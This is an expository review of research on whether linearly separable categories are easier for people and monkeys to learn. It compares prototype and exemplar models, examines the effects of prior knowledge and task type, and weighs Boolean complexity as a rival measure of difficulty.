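Responses to the two shapes that Levering and colleagues held back until the test also give the critics some support. These shapes, 000 and 111, are the prototypes of the LS categories, and both prototype and exemplar models predict that people will put 000 in A and 111 in B. In the context model, the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + s), which is above one half for every s below 1. It is about 0.91 when s is 0.1, the value that matches the group's test accuracy. The LS learners made the expected choice 53.7% of the time, no better than chance. Even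 the 67 who classified every trained item correctly at test did no better.

The 144 LS learners did not answer at random, though: 55 gave the expected pair of answers, 45 gave exactly the reverse, and only 44 put both shapes in the same category. The reversals may have occurred because two rules fit the six training items. A learner can count whether a shape has more 1s or more 0s, but the categories also follow an odd-or-even rule, with an odd number of 1s in A and an even number in B. Anyone who noticed that changing one feature of a trained shape always produced either a shape in the other category or one they had never seen could extend the pattern and put 000 in B and 111 in A. If so, some people who were assumed to have learned the linear rule did not learn it from the training items.

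Another measure on the poster supports the same conclusion. On six trials, Levering and colleagues asked LS learners whether a prototype or a training item was more typical of its category. Only 20 of 69 chose the prototype on more than half of the trials, and these participants had learned no better or worse than those who usually preferred the training items.

In the NLS structure, 000 is slightly more similar to the remembered members of A, and 111 to those of B. The NLS group classified them this way 56% of the time. Levering and colleagues describe this as reliably better than chance, but their test statistic of 16.4 fits a comparison with 0%. Using the average and spread they report, a comparison with 50%, the chance level, gives a statistic of about 1.8, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. There is therefore little evidence that either group applied what it had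 learned to new shapes.

Levering and colleagues limit their conclusion to the materials and structures they used. They mention earlier studies in which people learned linearly separable (LS) categories better. Those studies used categories that had more members or were more clearly distinct, but arguably didn't control similarity as well. Rosedahl and Ashby later matched LS and nonlinearly separable (NLS) categories of striped disks as closely as they could and found no advantage for either.

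## Larger and better separated categories, where linear separability helps

Small, poorly separated categories encourage memorising because each item returns often enough to become familiar, and because the members of each category resemble one another too little for a summary to be a good guide. In *Straight talk about linear separability*, Smith, Murray and Minda repeated earlier comparisons with larger, more clearly separated categories. According to Smith and Minda, with such categories the prototype model fit about half of the learners better than the exemplar model did between trials 225 and 392. The exemplar model fit much better on small categories.

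Rosedahl and Ashby nevertheless count the 1997 research among the studies that found linearly separable (LS) and non-linearly separable (NLS) categories equally hard overall. But they add that people did badly on the exception items and so may have been using a linear strategy. In 1998 Smith and Minda tracked learners in four experiments of 32 students each to see when people adopt such a strategy and when they give it up.

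### Fourteen nonsense words

The first two experiments used the six-letter nonsense words, seven to a category. In one version the prototypes were "gafuzi" and "wysero". Each LS category contained its prototype, two words that differed from it in one letter, and four that differed in two. Each NLS category contained its prototype, five words that differed from it in one letter, and one exception that shared five letters with the opposite prototype. The exception in the "gafuzi" category was "wysezo", and the exception in the "wysero" category was "gafezi".

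Both structures have a ratio of 1.83, which falls to 1.66 when each word's match with itself is excluded. That is still far above the 0.75 for Medin and Schwanenflugel's six faces. Smith and Minda also made each letter position equally informative in the two structures, so attending to a particular letter could not help more with the LS words than with the NLS words.

After 392 trials in Experiment 1, the group learning linearly separable categories was right 84% of the time, and the group learning nonlinearly separable categories was right 81% of the time. After 560 trials in Experiment 2, the figures were 89% and 86%. Smith and Minda do not report that either of these small differences was reliable.

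Even a reliable gap of this size would not have supported the prototype model. In Smith and Minda's version, the chance of a correct answer equals the proportion of letters a word shares with its prototype, weighted by attention. Words in both structures share an average of 4.57 of six letters with their prototypes, so with equal attention the model predicts 76% for each. The context model, which is an exemplar model, predicts a small LS advantage with these larger categories, because each NLS prototype is one letter away from an exception in the other category, whereas every LS word is at least two letters away from any word in the other category. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by s = 0.35, the context model gives 88% for the LS words and 85% for the NLS words, almost exactly the final scores in Experiment 2.

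Smith and Minda's Experiment 3 used eight four-letter words in the structures from Medin and Schwanenflugel's second experiment, with ratios of about 1.2. In the 1981 experiment, the NLS group made fewer errors than the LS group. In Smith and Minda's, the LS group did better, finishing at 93% against 82% for the NLS group, although the NLS categories were slightly more tightly clustered. The measures differ, since the 1981 result counts errors throughout training and Smith and Minda's percentages are from the end, and Smith and Minda had only 16 people per group. The LS advantage was the largest in the four experiments, even though categories this small and poorly separated were expected to hide one.

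### Two hundred trials of getting the exceptions wrong

Total accuracy is weak evidence that someone has gone beyond a linear rule, so accuracy on the exceptions is more informative. A person who looked only at the fourth letter could sort 12 of the 14 NLS words correctly, and a rule that gave the fifth letter five times the weight of each of the others could sort 13.

In Experiment 2, people's accuracy on the two NLS prototypes rose sharply during the first 224 trials, but accuracy on the exceptions did not rise. People put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put the ordinary words in the right one. By then they had seen each exception 16 times and heard a buzz after each mistake. Smith and Minda conclude that people began by strongly assuming the categories were linearly separable, and in effect swapped the two exceptions between categories, which turned the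 NLS categories into LS ones.

People later learned the exceptions too. By the sixth stretch of 56 trials, no setting of the prototype model could produce their combination of average scores on prototypes and exceptions. The strict form of the constraint, that people cannot learn NLS categories, therefore fails here too, but the experiment supports the claim about how people begin learning.

One model fails early in training and the other fails late. The table shows what each predicts for the NLS words if a person attends equally to all six letters and never guesses. In the context model, each mismatch multiplies similarity by s = e^(−c/6), where c is sensitivity. So s is 0.72 when c is 2 and 0.11 when c is 13.5, the average c that Smith and Minda estimated for the end of Experiment 2.

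| Model | Prototypes correct | Ordinary words correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | 100% | 83% | 17% |
| Context model, c = 2 | 73% | 68% | 40% |
| Context model, c = 13.5 | 94% | 99% | 86% |

With equal attention, the context model never predicts accuracy below about 39% on the exceptions, because an exception always matches its own stored copy. Uneven attention can lower this prediction, but only by lowering predicted accuracy on the prototypes too. When Smith and Minda fitted the model to people's early scores on the exceptions, its predictions for the prototypes were 19 percentage points too low on average. When they fitted it to the scores on the prototypes, its predictions for the exceptions were 44 points too high.

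Smith and Minda also fitted both models to each person's answers, measuring misfit as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed accuracy across the words. For the NLS group in Experiment 2, misfit averaged 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model in the first three stretches, then 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model in the last three. In the LS group, the exemplar model again fit better at the end, with a misfit of 0.20 compared with 0.43 for the prototype model, but neither model had a reliable advantage at the start. In Experiment 1, the prototype model had an early advantage in both groups. LS words are a weaker test because they include no exceptions for which the models' predictions differ sharply.

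The prototype model's early advantage of less than 0.1 looks small, so Smith and Minda simulated 500 people who used only prototypes and 500 who used only remembered examples. For the simulated prototype users, the prototype model's advantage was 0.07, about the same as for the real learners in Experiment 1. The advantage for the real learners was therefore about as large as one could expect if they had all relied on prototypes.

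Learners might also neglect the exceptions early on because they are following a rule based on one or two letters. When Smith and Minda fitted such rules to the NLS group in Experiment 1, even the best two-letter rule had a misfit of 1.14, compared with about 0.50 for the prototype model. The comparison somewhat favored the prototype model because it did not allow for slips in applying the rules, but the difference is large.

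### From prototypes to memorised words

Smith and Minda then fitted a model in which a person sometimes guesses, sometimes compares a word with the prototypes, and sometimes recalls the answer for that word. The model followed the NLS group's performance throughout Experiment 2. In the model, guessing declined early, comparison with prototypes was the main strategy until about trial 400, and recall was the main strategy after that.

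Learners have good reason to proceed in this order, because every word gives some information about which letters are typical, but only one word in fourteen gives practice on any particular exception. The words also reuse the same twelve letters, which makes them easy to confuse, and nobody told the participants that words would repeat. Smith and Minda cite 1978 work by Reed in which people learned categories much faster than they learned to identify individual items.

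The eight-word categories produced no early prototype stage. People improved on the prototypes and the exceptions together, and the exemplar model fitted their last three stretches far better than it fitted the NLS group's, with a misfit of 0.13 against 0.73. Each word came up 70 times in 560 trials, compared with 40 for each of the longer words, and the prototypes were a much poorer guide to category membership. In Experiment 4, Smith and Minda replaced the words with drawings of bugs that varied in features such as body length, eyes and legs. Learners of the 14-bug NLS categories again started out like prototype users, unlike learners of the eight-bug categories.

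These experiments changed the number of items, features and repetitions, and the clarity of the categories, all at the same time. They show that the early linear stage depends on the category structure, but not which of these differences matters most.

### How averaging hides prototype users

Researchers who fit a model to a group's average can miss this stage. Suppose half of a group puts the exceptions in the right category 20% of the time and the other half does so 90% of the time. The average is 55%, which the context model can easily produce, although nobody in the group scored near it. The low scorers may be using prototypes and the high scorers memory, but the average looks like that of a group of moderately good exemplar learners.

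Something similar happens without official exceptions. When the prototypes are "banuly" and "kepiro", for example, one person learning the LS words may rely on the first and last letters and struggle with "kanulo", which belongs with "banuly" but shares those letters with "kepiro". Another may rely on different letters and struggle with a different word. Each person's scores are uneven across words, but averaging over the group evens them out. The prototype model can still fit these averages, but now the exemplar model can too, so the evidence against the exemplar model disappears.

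Smith and Minda ranked each LS learner's words from worst to best before averaging, to recover the individual patterns. The actual scores then spread more widely, at both ends, than the exemplar model could predict. People also switch strategies at different times. In the last three stretches of Experiment 1, the prototype model fit better for 17, 16 and 10 of the 32 participants, respectively.

### Blurred memories as an alternative explanation

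Exemplar theorists can explain the early pattern without prototypes. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity changes as people attend to different features and become more sensitive to differences. When sensitivity is low, an exemplar model behaves almost linearly. If s is just below 1, say 1 − ε, an item with n mismatches has a similarity of about 1 − nε. Each mismatch then subtracts roughly the same amount, so for categories of equal size, comparing total similarities amounts to comparing average distances, which is a linear rule. As sensitivity rises, s falls, close matches count for more, and the boundary can become nonlinear.

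Low sensitivity also pushes the predictions towards 50%, as the table shows for c = 2. Exemplar theorists have therefore sometimes added a parameter, γ, which raises the total similarities to a power:

P(A | x) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ)

When γ is above 1, people choose the more similar category more often than its share of the total similarity predicts. With c = 2 and γ = 3, predicted accuracy becomes 95% for the prototypes, 90% for the ordinary words and 23% for the exceptions. This is close to the prototype model's pattern.

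Smith and Minda tested this version on the early NLS trials of Experiment 2. The best-fitting settings averaged 2.0 for sensitivity and 3.4 for γ, very near the values at which the model's predictions best match those of a prototype model. Smith and Minda prefer the prototype description because it is simpler and makes clear why people's settings should fall in such a narrow range. But if the two models can make such similar predictions, we cannot tell from their fits whether people stored an average or a set of blurred examples.

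Learners of the larger categories made mistakes on the exceptions, whichever model explains them. Their boundary between the categories was nearly straight at first and curved later. On Smith and Minda's account, they began by assuming that the categories were linearly separable. On the exemplar account, they may not have assumed this, but could not yet tell the words apart well enough to treat the exceptions differently.

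### Four categories at once

Blair and Homa's 2001 experiment provides more direct evidence that NLS categories can be harder to learn. People learned four categories of either three or nine patterns each. The LS categories were easier to learn than the NLS ones, although their overall category structure was equivalent. More people behaved as though under a linear constraint when the categories were large, and an exemplar model failed to account for much of the data.

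Rosedahl and Ashby accept that the NLS categories were harder, but object that having four categories complicates the definition of linear separability. Two categories are linearly separable if a single linear boundary divides them. For more than two, the definition could require a linear boundary between each category and all the others combined, a linear boundary between each pair of categories, or a weighted sum for each category such that every item scores highest on the sum for its own category.

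These requirements are not equivalent. For example, suppose three categories contain objects of sizes 1, 2 and 3, respectively. A single threshold can separate any two of the categories, but no single threshold separates the middle category from the other two. All three can also be sorted correctly by giving each object a score for each category and choosing the highest, with scores of 0 for small, x − 1.5 for medium and 2x − 4 for large, where x is the object's size. Whether the middle category counts as linearly separable therefore depends on which requirement the experimenter adopts. A prototype model meets the last requirement, because finding the nearest of several prototypes is equivalent to finding the highest of several weighted sums.

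Smith, Chapman and Redford (2010) extended Blair and Homa's procedure to rhesus monkeys in *Stages of Category Learning in Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans (Homo sapiens)*. Both monkeys and people improved first on typical items and only later on the exceptions, so the early stage does not seem to require language or schooling. Smith and colleagues suggest that this stage may suit the natural world, where the members of many kinds broadly resemble one another.

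### Exclusive-or in monkeys and people

Exclusive-or (XOR) categories are a harder test, since they have no typical members to help a learner make early progress. *The Learning of Exclusive-Or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans* (2011) reports how both species performed on them. According to *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, the items were two-coloured disks, with green-yellow and blue-red disks in one category and blue-yellow and green-red disks in the other. Each colour appeared equally often in both categories, so only the combination of colours indicated the category.

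Both species kept making errors in all three versions of the task, which differed in the number of features. People eventually solved the problem, while monkeys learned it less well. The 2011 paper interprets the persistent errors as evidence of a linear-separability constraint in both species, because a learner who could readily use combinations of colours would correct the errors with feedback, whereas one who adds up the evidence from each colour would keep making them.

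People eventually learned the XOR categories, so linear separability is not a strict constraint on their learning. They learned slowly, which fits the weaker claim that NLS categories take longer, but XOR differs from LS categories in more than linear separability. Its members are also as badly clustered as possible. Each disk shares no colour with the other member of its category and one colour with each member of the opposite category. If each disk's match with itself counts, average similarity is one colour both within and between categories, which gives a structure ratio of exactly 1.

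No LS pair can match that ratio. If a weighted sum separates two categories, the average member of one scores higher than the average member of the other, so the averages must differ. For categories of equal size whose features are coded as 0 or 1, average similarity within categories, counting self-matches, exceeds average similarity between them by |a − b|², where a and b are the category averages. This difference is zero for XOR and positive for every LS pair. XOR therefore cannot be used in the kind of matched comparison that Medin and Schwanenflugel introduced and in which Levering and colleagues found an NLS advantage.

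Exemplar theory also predicts difficulty with these disks. The context model reaches 90% accuracy on the four XOR items only if s falls to about 0.06, which means that two disks differing in one colour seem almost unrelated. A learner with less distinct memories would keep making errors even with no preference for linear boundaries. Persistent errors therefore cannot establish a linear constraint, though they are compatible with one.

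How easily people learn a category also depends on the materials. People in the experiments of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins learned an XOR category of black and white shapes fairly easily, and could put the rule into words. People have no familiar concept for green-yellow and blue-red disks. The 2011 paper suggests that people sometimes overcome the constraint through language, which monkeys lack.

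## Prior knowledge and the learner's task

Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words*, report seven experiments in which people learned categories of colours or shapes more easily when the features were easy to name. Knowledge of what the features mean can even change which of two category structures is easier to learn.

When Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared two category structures in 1961 using simple shapes, people found the XOR category easier than the linearly separable (LS) two-out-of-three category. In *Linear Separability and Concept Learning* (1986), Wattenmaker, Dewey, Murphy and Medin used the same structures for descriptions of people, whom participants had to classify as house painters or construction workers. This time the LS structure was easier. For other participants, who received a hint that painters may work on interiors or exteriors, the XOR structure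 was easier again.

### Two kinds of hint

Waldmann and colleagues explain why the hint mattered. In the linearly separable version, participants could add up the features that suited a painter and those that suited a construction worker. In the non-linearly separable version, some painters worked inside and all year round, while others worked outside and not in winter. Neither "works inside" nor "works all year" was on its own evidence for either job. Once participants thought of interior and exterior painters, the two combinations made sense as two ways of doing the same job.

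Another hint in the 1986 experiments helped people learn LS categories. The items were objects with features such as "easy to grasp" and "made of metal", which seem unrelated without the idea of a hammer. Participants who heard that the category had to do with whether an object could serve as a hammer learned it much more readily than participants who got no hint.

With the hammer hint, learners know in advance which value of each feature counts in favour of the category. In a model that learns weights, this is like starting with roughly the right weights instead of arbitrary ones, and Waldmann and colleagues accept that a theory of learning by association could explain such effects this way. The painter hint must also make people notice a combination of features.

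### Adding up evidence about people

Wattenmaker later found that people often add up evidence about other people without any hint. In the experiments that Wattenmaker (1995), in *Domains, Knowledge Structures, and Integration Strategies*, describes, participants received eight descriptions and divided them into two labelled groups of four. One set described rock concerts and poetry readings, using four features:

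- a large or a small audience
- many or few intoxicated people
- several rude people, or mostly polite ones
- a jovial or a serious atmosphere

Four of the descriptions had three features typical of a rock concert and one typical of a poetry reading. The other four had the opposite mix. A participant who counted typical features would put the first four under "rock concert", which Wattenmaker calls a summation sort. This is only one of 70 possible ways to divide the descriptions. The sets about objects had the same structure. In one set, the labels were "bird" and "not bird", and one description was of something that flies, is light, and eats worms and insects, but does not nest in a tree.

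Fifty people each sorted one set of social events and one set of objects. They produced summation sorts 48% of the time for the events and 12% for the objects. Wattenmaker then tested 96 new participants with more abstract properties of objects, such as being fragile or valuable. The rate for objects rose to 54%, but was 80% for personality traits such as caution. Wattenmaker's main journal article on the subject, also from 1995, reports seven sorting experiments that together produced 201 summation sorts for social materials and 97 for objects.

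The labels "social" and "object" only roughly describe whatever causes the difference. Among the social events, the rate ranged from 29% for rock concerts and poetry readings to 73% for political rallies and films. Wattenmaker, Filak and Mendoza (2000), in *Domains, Knowledge, and Constraints on Classification*, also found that people grouped descriptions by overall resemblance more often for traits than for occupations or social events.

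Sorting is also an imperfect test of linear separability. In *Linear Separability as a Constraint on Information Integration*, Wattenmaker and Schwertz (1993) report that participants who did not add up the features of objects often sorted by a single feature. The paper treats this as inconsistent with forming linearly separable categories, but categories defined by a single feature are linearly separable too. The low rates of linearly separable sorting it reports for objects therefore show only that people seldom gave several features similar weight.

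A learning experiment by Wattenmaker and Schwertz is more direct. They taught 152 students either an LS or an NLS pair of categories, with eight items in total. For some students the items were people, described by features such as "talkative" or "thoughtful", and the categories were active and passive. For others they were animals, described by features such as "muscular" or "armored", and the categories were predators and prey. With the active or predatory value of each feature written as 1, the structures were:

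- LS: A = 1110, 1011, 1101, 0111 and B = 0001, 1100, 0110, 1010
- NLS: A = 1000, 1010, 1111, 0111 and B = 0001, 0100, 1011, 0000

Every A item in the LS structure has three 1s, and no B item has more than two. In the NLS structure, each category contains a pair of opposites, 1000 and 0111 in A and 0100 and 1011 in B, so no weighted sum can work. Training stopped after two blocks without an error or after 16 blocks, so someone who guessed throughout would have made about 64 errors. The averages were far lower:

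| Materials | Errors on LS categories | Errors on NLS categories |
|---|---|---|
| People, active or passive | 16.2 | 28.7 |
| Animals, predator or prey | 30.8 | 24.0 |

In the NLS structure, four pairs of items from the same category share three of their four features, as do three pairs from opposite categories. The LS structure has no such pairs within a category and six between categories. The context model predicts easier learning when very similar items belong to the same category, so it predicts an NLS advantage. Students who learned about animals showed that advantage, but those who learned about people showed a large LS advantage. A model cannot predict both results if its only input is the 1s and 0s and its settings are the same for both materials. The evidence is weakest for the NLS structure, where the difference between the people and animal materials was only borderline statistically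 significant.

Wattenmaker and Schwertz suggest several reasons why people add up evidence when judging other people. Traits are flexible enough that almost anyone can reconcile contradictory ones, such as happy and sad, so a mostly lively person who is also timid can still be an extrovert. Many traits also bear on the same underlying quality, so people can add them up as evidence for it. Objects, by contrast, more readily bring specific examples to mind, and their features depend on one another. For example, one participant reasoned that a heavy object would do as a hammer as long as it was easy to grasp.

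Even the hammer theme does not guarantee that people will add up features. When Wattenmaker and Schwertz used it for sorting, with the label in view, 35% of the sorts in one experiment and 19% in another were summation sorts, compared with 77% and 69% for extroverts. The 1986 result showed only an improvement over having no theme.

### A causal story told beforehand

In these comparisons, both the features and the knowledge differed. Waldmann and Holyoak (1990), in *Can Causal Induction Be Reduced to Associative Learning*, kept the features the same and changed only the story participants heard before training.

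They handed 40 students index cards one at a time. Each card described an imaginary person's weight, pallor and perspiration, and each feature had a high or a low intensity. For weight, "anorexic" was high and "underweight" was low. The student answered yes or no, with feedback each time, until two error-free passes through the eight cards or a maximum number of trials. Some students learned an LS structure and others an NLS one, with H for high and L for low:

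| Card | Correct answer, LS | Correct answer, NLS |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | yes | yes |
| HHL | yes | no |
| HLH | yes | yes |
| LHH | yes | no |
| HLL | no | no |
| LHL | no | yes |
| LLH | no | no |
| LLL | no | yes |

In the LS structure, the answer is yes if at least two features are high. In the NLS structure, the answer is yes if the first and third features match, regardless of the second.

In one story, students heard that a disease was caused by a virus that could be more or less intense. An intense virus should make all the symptoms severe and a mild one should make them all slight, so symptoms of matching intensity are a sign of infection. This is close to the NLS rule, except that a common cause should also affect the irrelevant symptom. The other story described an experiment in which some people's appearance produced a new emotional response in observers, and students had to predict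 who would produce it. Here the features are separate causes rather than effects, so they may add up, but there is no reason for them to match.

The story affected how hard each structure was to learn, even though the cards and the correct answers were the same for both stories. A model that only associates features with answers predicts no such effect. Students who heard about the emotional response found the LS structure easier, while the disease story made the NLS structure easier than it was with the other story. Overall, students still made fewer errors on the LS structure. If the four groups were equal in size, the reported test statistics imply that the disease story removed the LS advantage but did not clearly reverse it, since the NLS advantage among students who heard that story was only about 6% as large as the LS advantage among the others.

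A follow-up used only NLS categories, with two symptoms that each had four levels of intensity. The story again affected how easily people learned, but telling them that the virus could vary in intensity made no significant difference. They may have worked this out from the cards.

Waldmann and colleagues (1995) tested this idea in five experiments, and in each one difficulty depended on how well the structure fitted the causal story. Participants knew nothing about some of the topics, which matters for the explanation in terms of starting weights. Someone who knows about house painters might already associate working inside with working all year, but people have no such associations for unfamiliar features. Waldmann and colleagues argue that learners applied the more general knowledge that effects of one cause tend to vary together, while independent causes need not.

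### Classifying an item or predicting a feature

The task can matter even without a story. Nearly all the experiments so far asked people to name an item's category. In everyday life, people often already know the category and want to predict something else, such as whether a neighbour's dog will bite. Psychologists study this with inference learning, in which participants see an item's category label and all but one of its features, then supply the missing feature.

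Yamauchi and Markman compared the two tasks in 1998 using LS categories, and Yamauchi, Love and Markman did the same in 2002 using NLS ones. The items were shapes that varied in form, size, colour and position:

- LS (1998): A = 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 and B = 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000
- NLS (2002): A = 1111, 1100, 0011 and B = 1101, 0110, 1000

A similar argument applies to the NLS categories, although they do not both contain pairs of opposites. The three B items sum to (2, 2, 1, 1), as do the A items 1100, counted twice, and 0011, counted once. Under any weights, these two sets of three scores have the same total, so no threshold can separate A from B.

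Participants trained for 30 blocks or until their accuracy was above 90% over three blocks. The table shows the average number of blocks they needed:

| Structure | Predicting a missing feature | Classifying |
|---|---|---|
| LS | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| NLS | 27.4 | 10.4 |

Inference learning was about twice as fast as classification for the LS categories but took well over twice as long for the NLS ones. The NLS difference may be larger than it appears, because anyone who never reached the criterion was given the maximum score of 30, and the inference average of 27.4 is close to that limit. Comparisons between the LS and NLS results are less reliable, because the LS experiment had eight items instead of six and excluded the few people who failed to reach the criterion.

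Love, Markman and Yamauchi (2000) argue in *Modeling Classification and Inference Learning* that predicting features draws attention to the internal structure of each category, whereas classifying draws attention to what distinguishes the categories. Knowing what a typical member is like helps with the linearly separable (LS) structure, whose prototypes are 1111 and 0000. It is misleading for the nonlinearly separable (NLS) structure, because the most common values in category B are 1, 1, 0 and 0, but the item 1100 belongs to category A.

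SUSTAIN, the model that groups similar items into clusters, reproduced all four averages. It usually formed two clusters, one for each prototype, when it predicted features of the LS categories, and six when it classified the same eight items. This fits another result from 1998, that people learned the LS categories more efficiently when they predicted features before classifying than when they did the tasks in the opposite order. ALCOVE, the exemplar network, could also match the four averages, by giving so much attention to the category label that it behaved like a prototype model. But that left little attention for the features, which it would have needed to classify the items later.

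The two tasks pose different problems, since people are given the category label in one and must produce it in the other. A prediction about whether LS categories are easier for people must therefore specify the task and what the learner believes about the features, as well as the category structure. Linear separability describes only the structure. Wattenmaker and Schwertz draw a similar conclusion, and propose that any general constraints should describe how knowledge, encoding and structure interact.

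### Do learners still face the structure on paper?

A defender of the linear constraint could reply that knowledge may change which features people encode, and that people then look for a linear rule on those features. Someone who has heard the painter hint could encode "fits one kind of painter" as a new feature, much as an extra feature for "both large and red" made the XOR squares separable. The categories would then be NLS in the original features but LS in the features the learner uses.

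Some evidence suggests that instructions can affect classification by changing how people encode features. In *Strategies and Classification Learning*, Medin and Smith (1981) had people classify schematic faces under three sets of instructions. One group tried to form a prototype of each category, another looked for a rule and its exceptions, and the third received neutral instructions. Medin and Smith concluded that the instructions changed only how much information people represented about each feature, and that everyone then used the information in the same way, although researchers had usually assumed that different strategies called for different models. The process they proposed was not necessarily linear, so the experiment supports the reply's claim about encoding but not its claim about linear rules.

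The reply is also too easy to make after the fact. Any category becomes linearly separable if "belongs to the category" is allowed as a feature, so a theorist who chooses the features after seeing the results can explain any outcome. To make a prediction, the theorist would have to find out how people encode the items before looking at their errors, for instance by asking them which items seem alike. Participants would need to hear the painter hint before judging similarity, since the hint may change their judgements.

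## Other measures of difficulty: similarity and length of rule

Two alternatives to linear separability as predictors of a category's difficulty are the length of the shortest rule that defines it and how much more its members resemble one another than they resemble non-members. Researchers usually test both on six category structures, including the exclusive-or (XOR) and two-out-of-three categories, from the 1961 experiments of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins.

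### Six ways to divide eight shapes

Three features with two values each give eight items, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them as category A. Most of these differ only in which feature plays which role, or in which value counts as 1. Once those differences are set aside, six types remain:

| Type | Example of category A | Description | Linearly separable? | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
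| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | The first feature decides | Yes | 1.0% |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | XOR: the first two features match, and the third is irrelevant | No | 3.2% |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | The first feature decides, except that 101 and 011 swap places | No | 6.1% |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | At least two of the three features are 0 | Yes | 6.5% |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | The first feature decides, except that 111 and 011 swap places | No | 7.5% |
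| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | The number of 1s is even | No | 14.3% |

The error rates come from *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994), which repeated the experiment partly because the original had tested only six people. The researchers taught 120 students two types each, so 40 learned each type. Training ended when a student made no errors in four consecutive passes through the eight shapes, or after 400 trials. The averages are low because anyone who finished early counted as making no further errors. Students made reliably fewer errors on Type II than on Types III, IV and V, which did not differ reliably from one another.

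Linear separability predicts this order badly. Type IV is linearly separable (LS), but it was about as hard as two non-linearly separable (NLS) types and harder than a third. Measuring how close each type comes to being separable does not help. The best linear rule correctly sorts all eight items in Types I and IV, seven in Types III and V, and six in Types II and VI. By that standard, Type II should be as hard as Type VI, but students made more than four times as many errors on Type VI.

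### Why Type II is easy, and when it stops being easy

Similarity alone also mispredicts the difficulty of Type II. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the context model predicts 77% correct for Type I, 72% for Type IV, 71% for Type III, 66% for Type V, 65% for Type II and 58% for Type VI, which would make Type II the second hardest.

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature in Type II, whereas they must attend to all three features in Types III, IV and V. The context model can include this by assuming that people divide a fixed amount of attention among the features. Moving the irrelevant feature's share to the other two lowers their mismatch factors from 0.3 to about 0.16, and predicted accuracy on Type II rises from 65% to 76%, above Type IV. ALCOVE, the exemplar network that learns how to distribute attention, fitted Nosofsky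 and colleagues' learning curves better than the other models they tried.

If this explanation is right, Type II should lose its advantage when people cannot attend to one feature at a time. *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) tested 288 people with integral dimensions. People tend to perceive such dimensions as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V, as the calculation with equal attention implies.

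Type II's advantage over Type IV can also disappear when people can tell the features apart but the differences are subtle. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (2005), Kurtz used patterned squares that varied in border colour, texture and the presence of a diagonal line. Over at most 72 trials, people were right 71% of the time on Type II and 72% on Type IV. More Type II learners completed a block of 12 trials without error (44% against 26%), but the difference was not reliable. Kurtz also cites a 2002 experiment by Bradley Love in which people only rated how pleasant the squares were and learned the categories incidentally. In that experiment, Type IV was easier than Type II, and Type II was as hard as Type VI. In 2013 Kurtz and four colleagues reported that instructions to look for a rule, and features that are easy to put into words, help people learn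 XOR.

A second experiment by Kurtz shows why a single score can mislead. The squares now varied in five features. One group learned an XOR category, and another learned LS categories in which every training item had at least four of its category's five typical features. The LS group was right more often during training (81% against 73%), but more of the XOR group completed a perfect block (50% against 31%), a difference that was not quite statistically significant. At the final test, 80% of the XOR learners scored either above 90% or below 65%, in roughly equal numbers. They had mostly either found the rule or missed it, while the LS learners improved quickly but kept making occasional errors. The comparison does not isolate linear separability, because the LS categories were much more tightly clustered and their learners saw each item twice as often.

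Kurtz's similarity ratings bear on whether people learn an NLS category by building a new feature. After training on three-feature squares, participants rated how alike each pair was. Among XOR learners, a match on either relevant feature alone predicted the ratings no better than a match on the irrelevant one. A match on the two relevant features taken together was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.62. Kurtz concludes that the learners had recoded the squares, not just shifted their attention. But participants gave the ratings after learning, so the ratings cannot show whether people learned the categories by recoding or recoded as a result of learning.

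### Counting the words in a rule

In 2000 Jacob Feldman proposed that difficulty depends on a category's Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest rule that defines the category using "and", "or" and "not", counting every mention of a feature. "Large and red" has a complexity of 2. Type I has a complexity of 1, and Type II has a complexity of 4, because its rule is "the first and second features are both 1, or the first and second are both 0". According to Rosedahl and Ashby, the measure, which does not include linear separability, accounted well for differences in difficulty across 41 category structures.

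The six-item categories from Medin and Schwanenflugel's matched comparison make a useful example. The NLS category A contains 001, 011 and 100. The first two of these have a 0 on the first feature and a 1 on the third, which is true of no item in the other category, so one clause covers both:

(first is 0 and third is 1) or (first is 1 and second is 0 and third is 0)

This rule mentions features five times. The LS category A contains 100, 010 and 001. Any two of these agree on only one feature, so there is less to combine:

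(first is 0 and ((second is 1 and third is 0) or (second is 0 and third is 1))) or (first is 1 and second is 0 and third is 0)

This one has eight mentions. Rosedahl and Ashby use the difference between five and eight to explain why Levering and colleagues found the NLS categories easier.

The size of that difference depends on two shapes, 000 and 111, that nobody saw during training. Both rules exclude them from category A, but a learner needs to sort only the six training shapes. For the LS categories, the rule "at least two features are 0" is enough, and it takes five mentions: (first is 0 and (second is 0 or third is 0)) or (second is 0 and third is 0). For the NLS categories, a rule with four mentions is enough: (first is 0 and third is 1) or (second is 0 and third is 0). The NLS rule is still shorter, but by one mention instead of three.

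Rosedahl and Ashby also count the 1981 null result as support for Boolean complexity, because it showed no effect of linear separability. But the faces in that experiment's final comparison had the same structures as the shapes in the replication, so Boolean complexity predicts an NLS advantage for the faces too, even if the experiment was too small to detect one reliably.

The measure has a more serious problem with the six types. Rosedahl and Ashby give Types III, IV and V a complexity of 6 each, which fits their similar error rates. But Types III and IV have shorter rules. Type III needs only four mentions of features: (first is 0 and third is 0) or (second is 0 and third is 1). Type IV needs five, as in the rule for "at least two features are 0". On a strict reading of the definition, Type III should be as easy as Type II, but students made nearly twice as many errors on it. They may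 not have found the short rule. It uses the third feature to determine which of the other two matters, and the third feature alone gives no information about the category.

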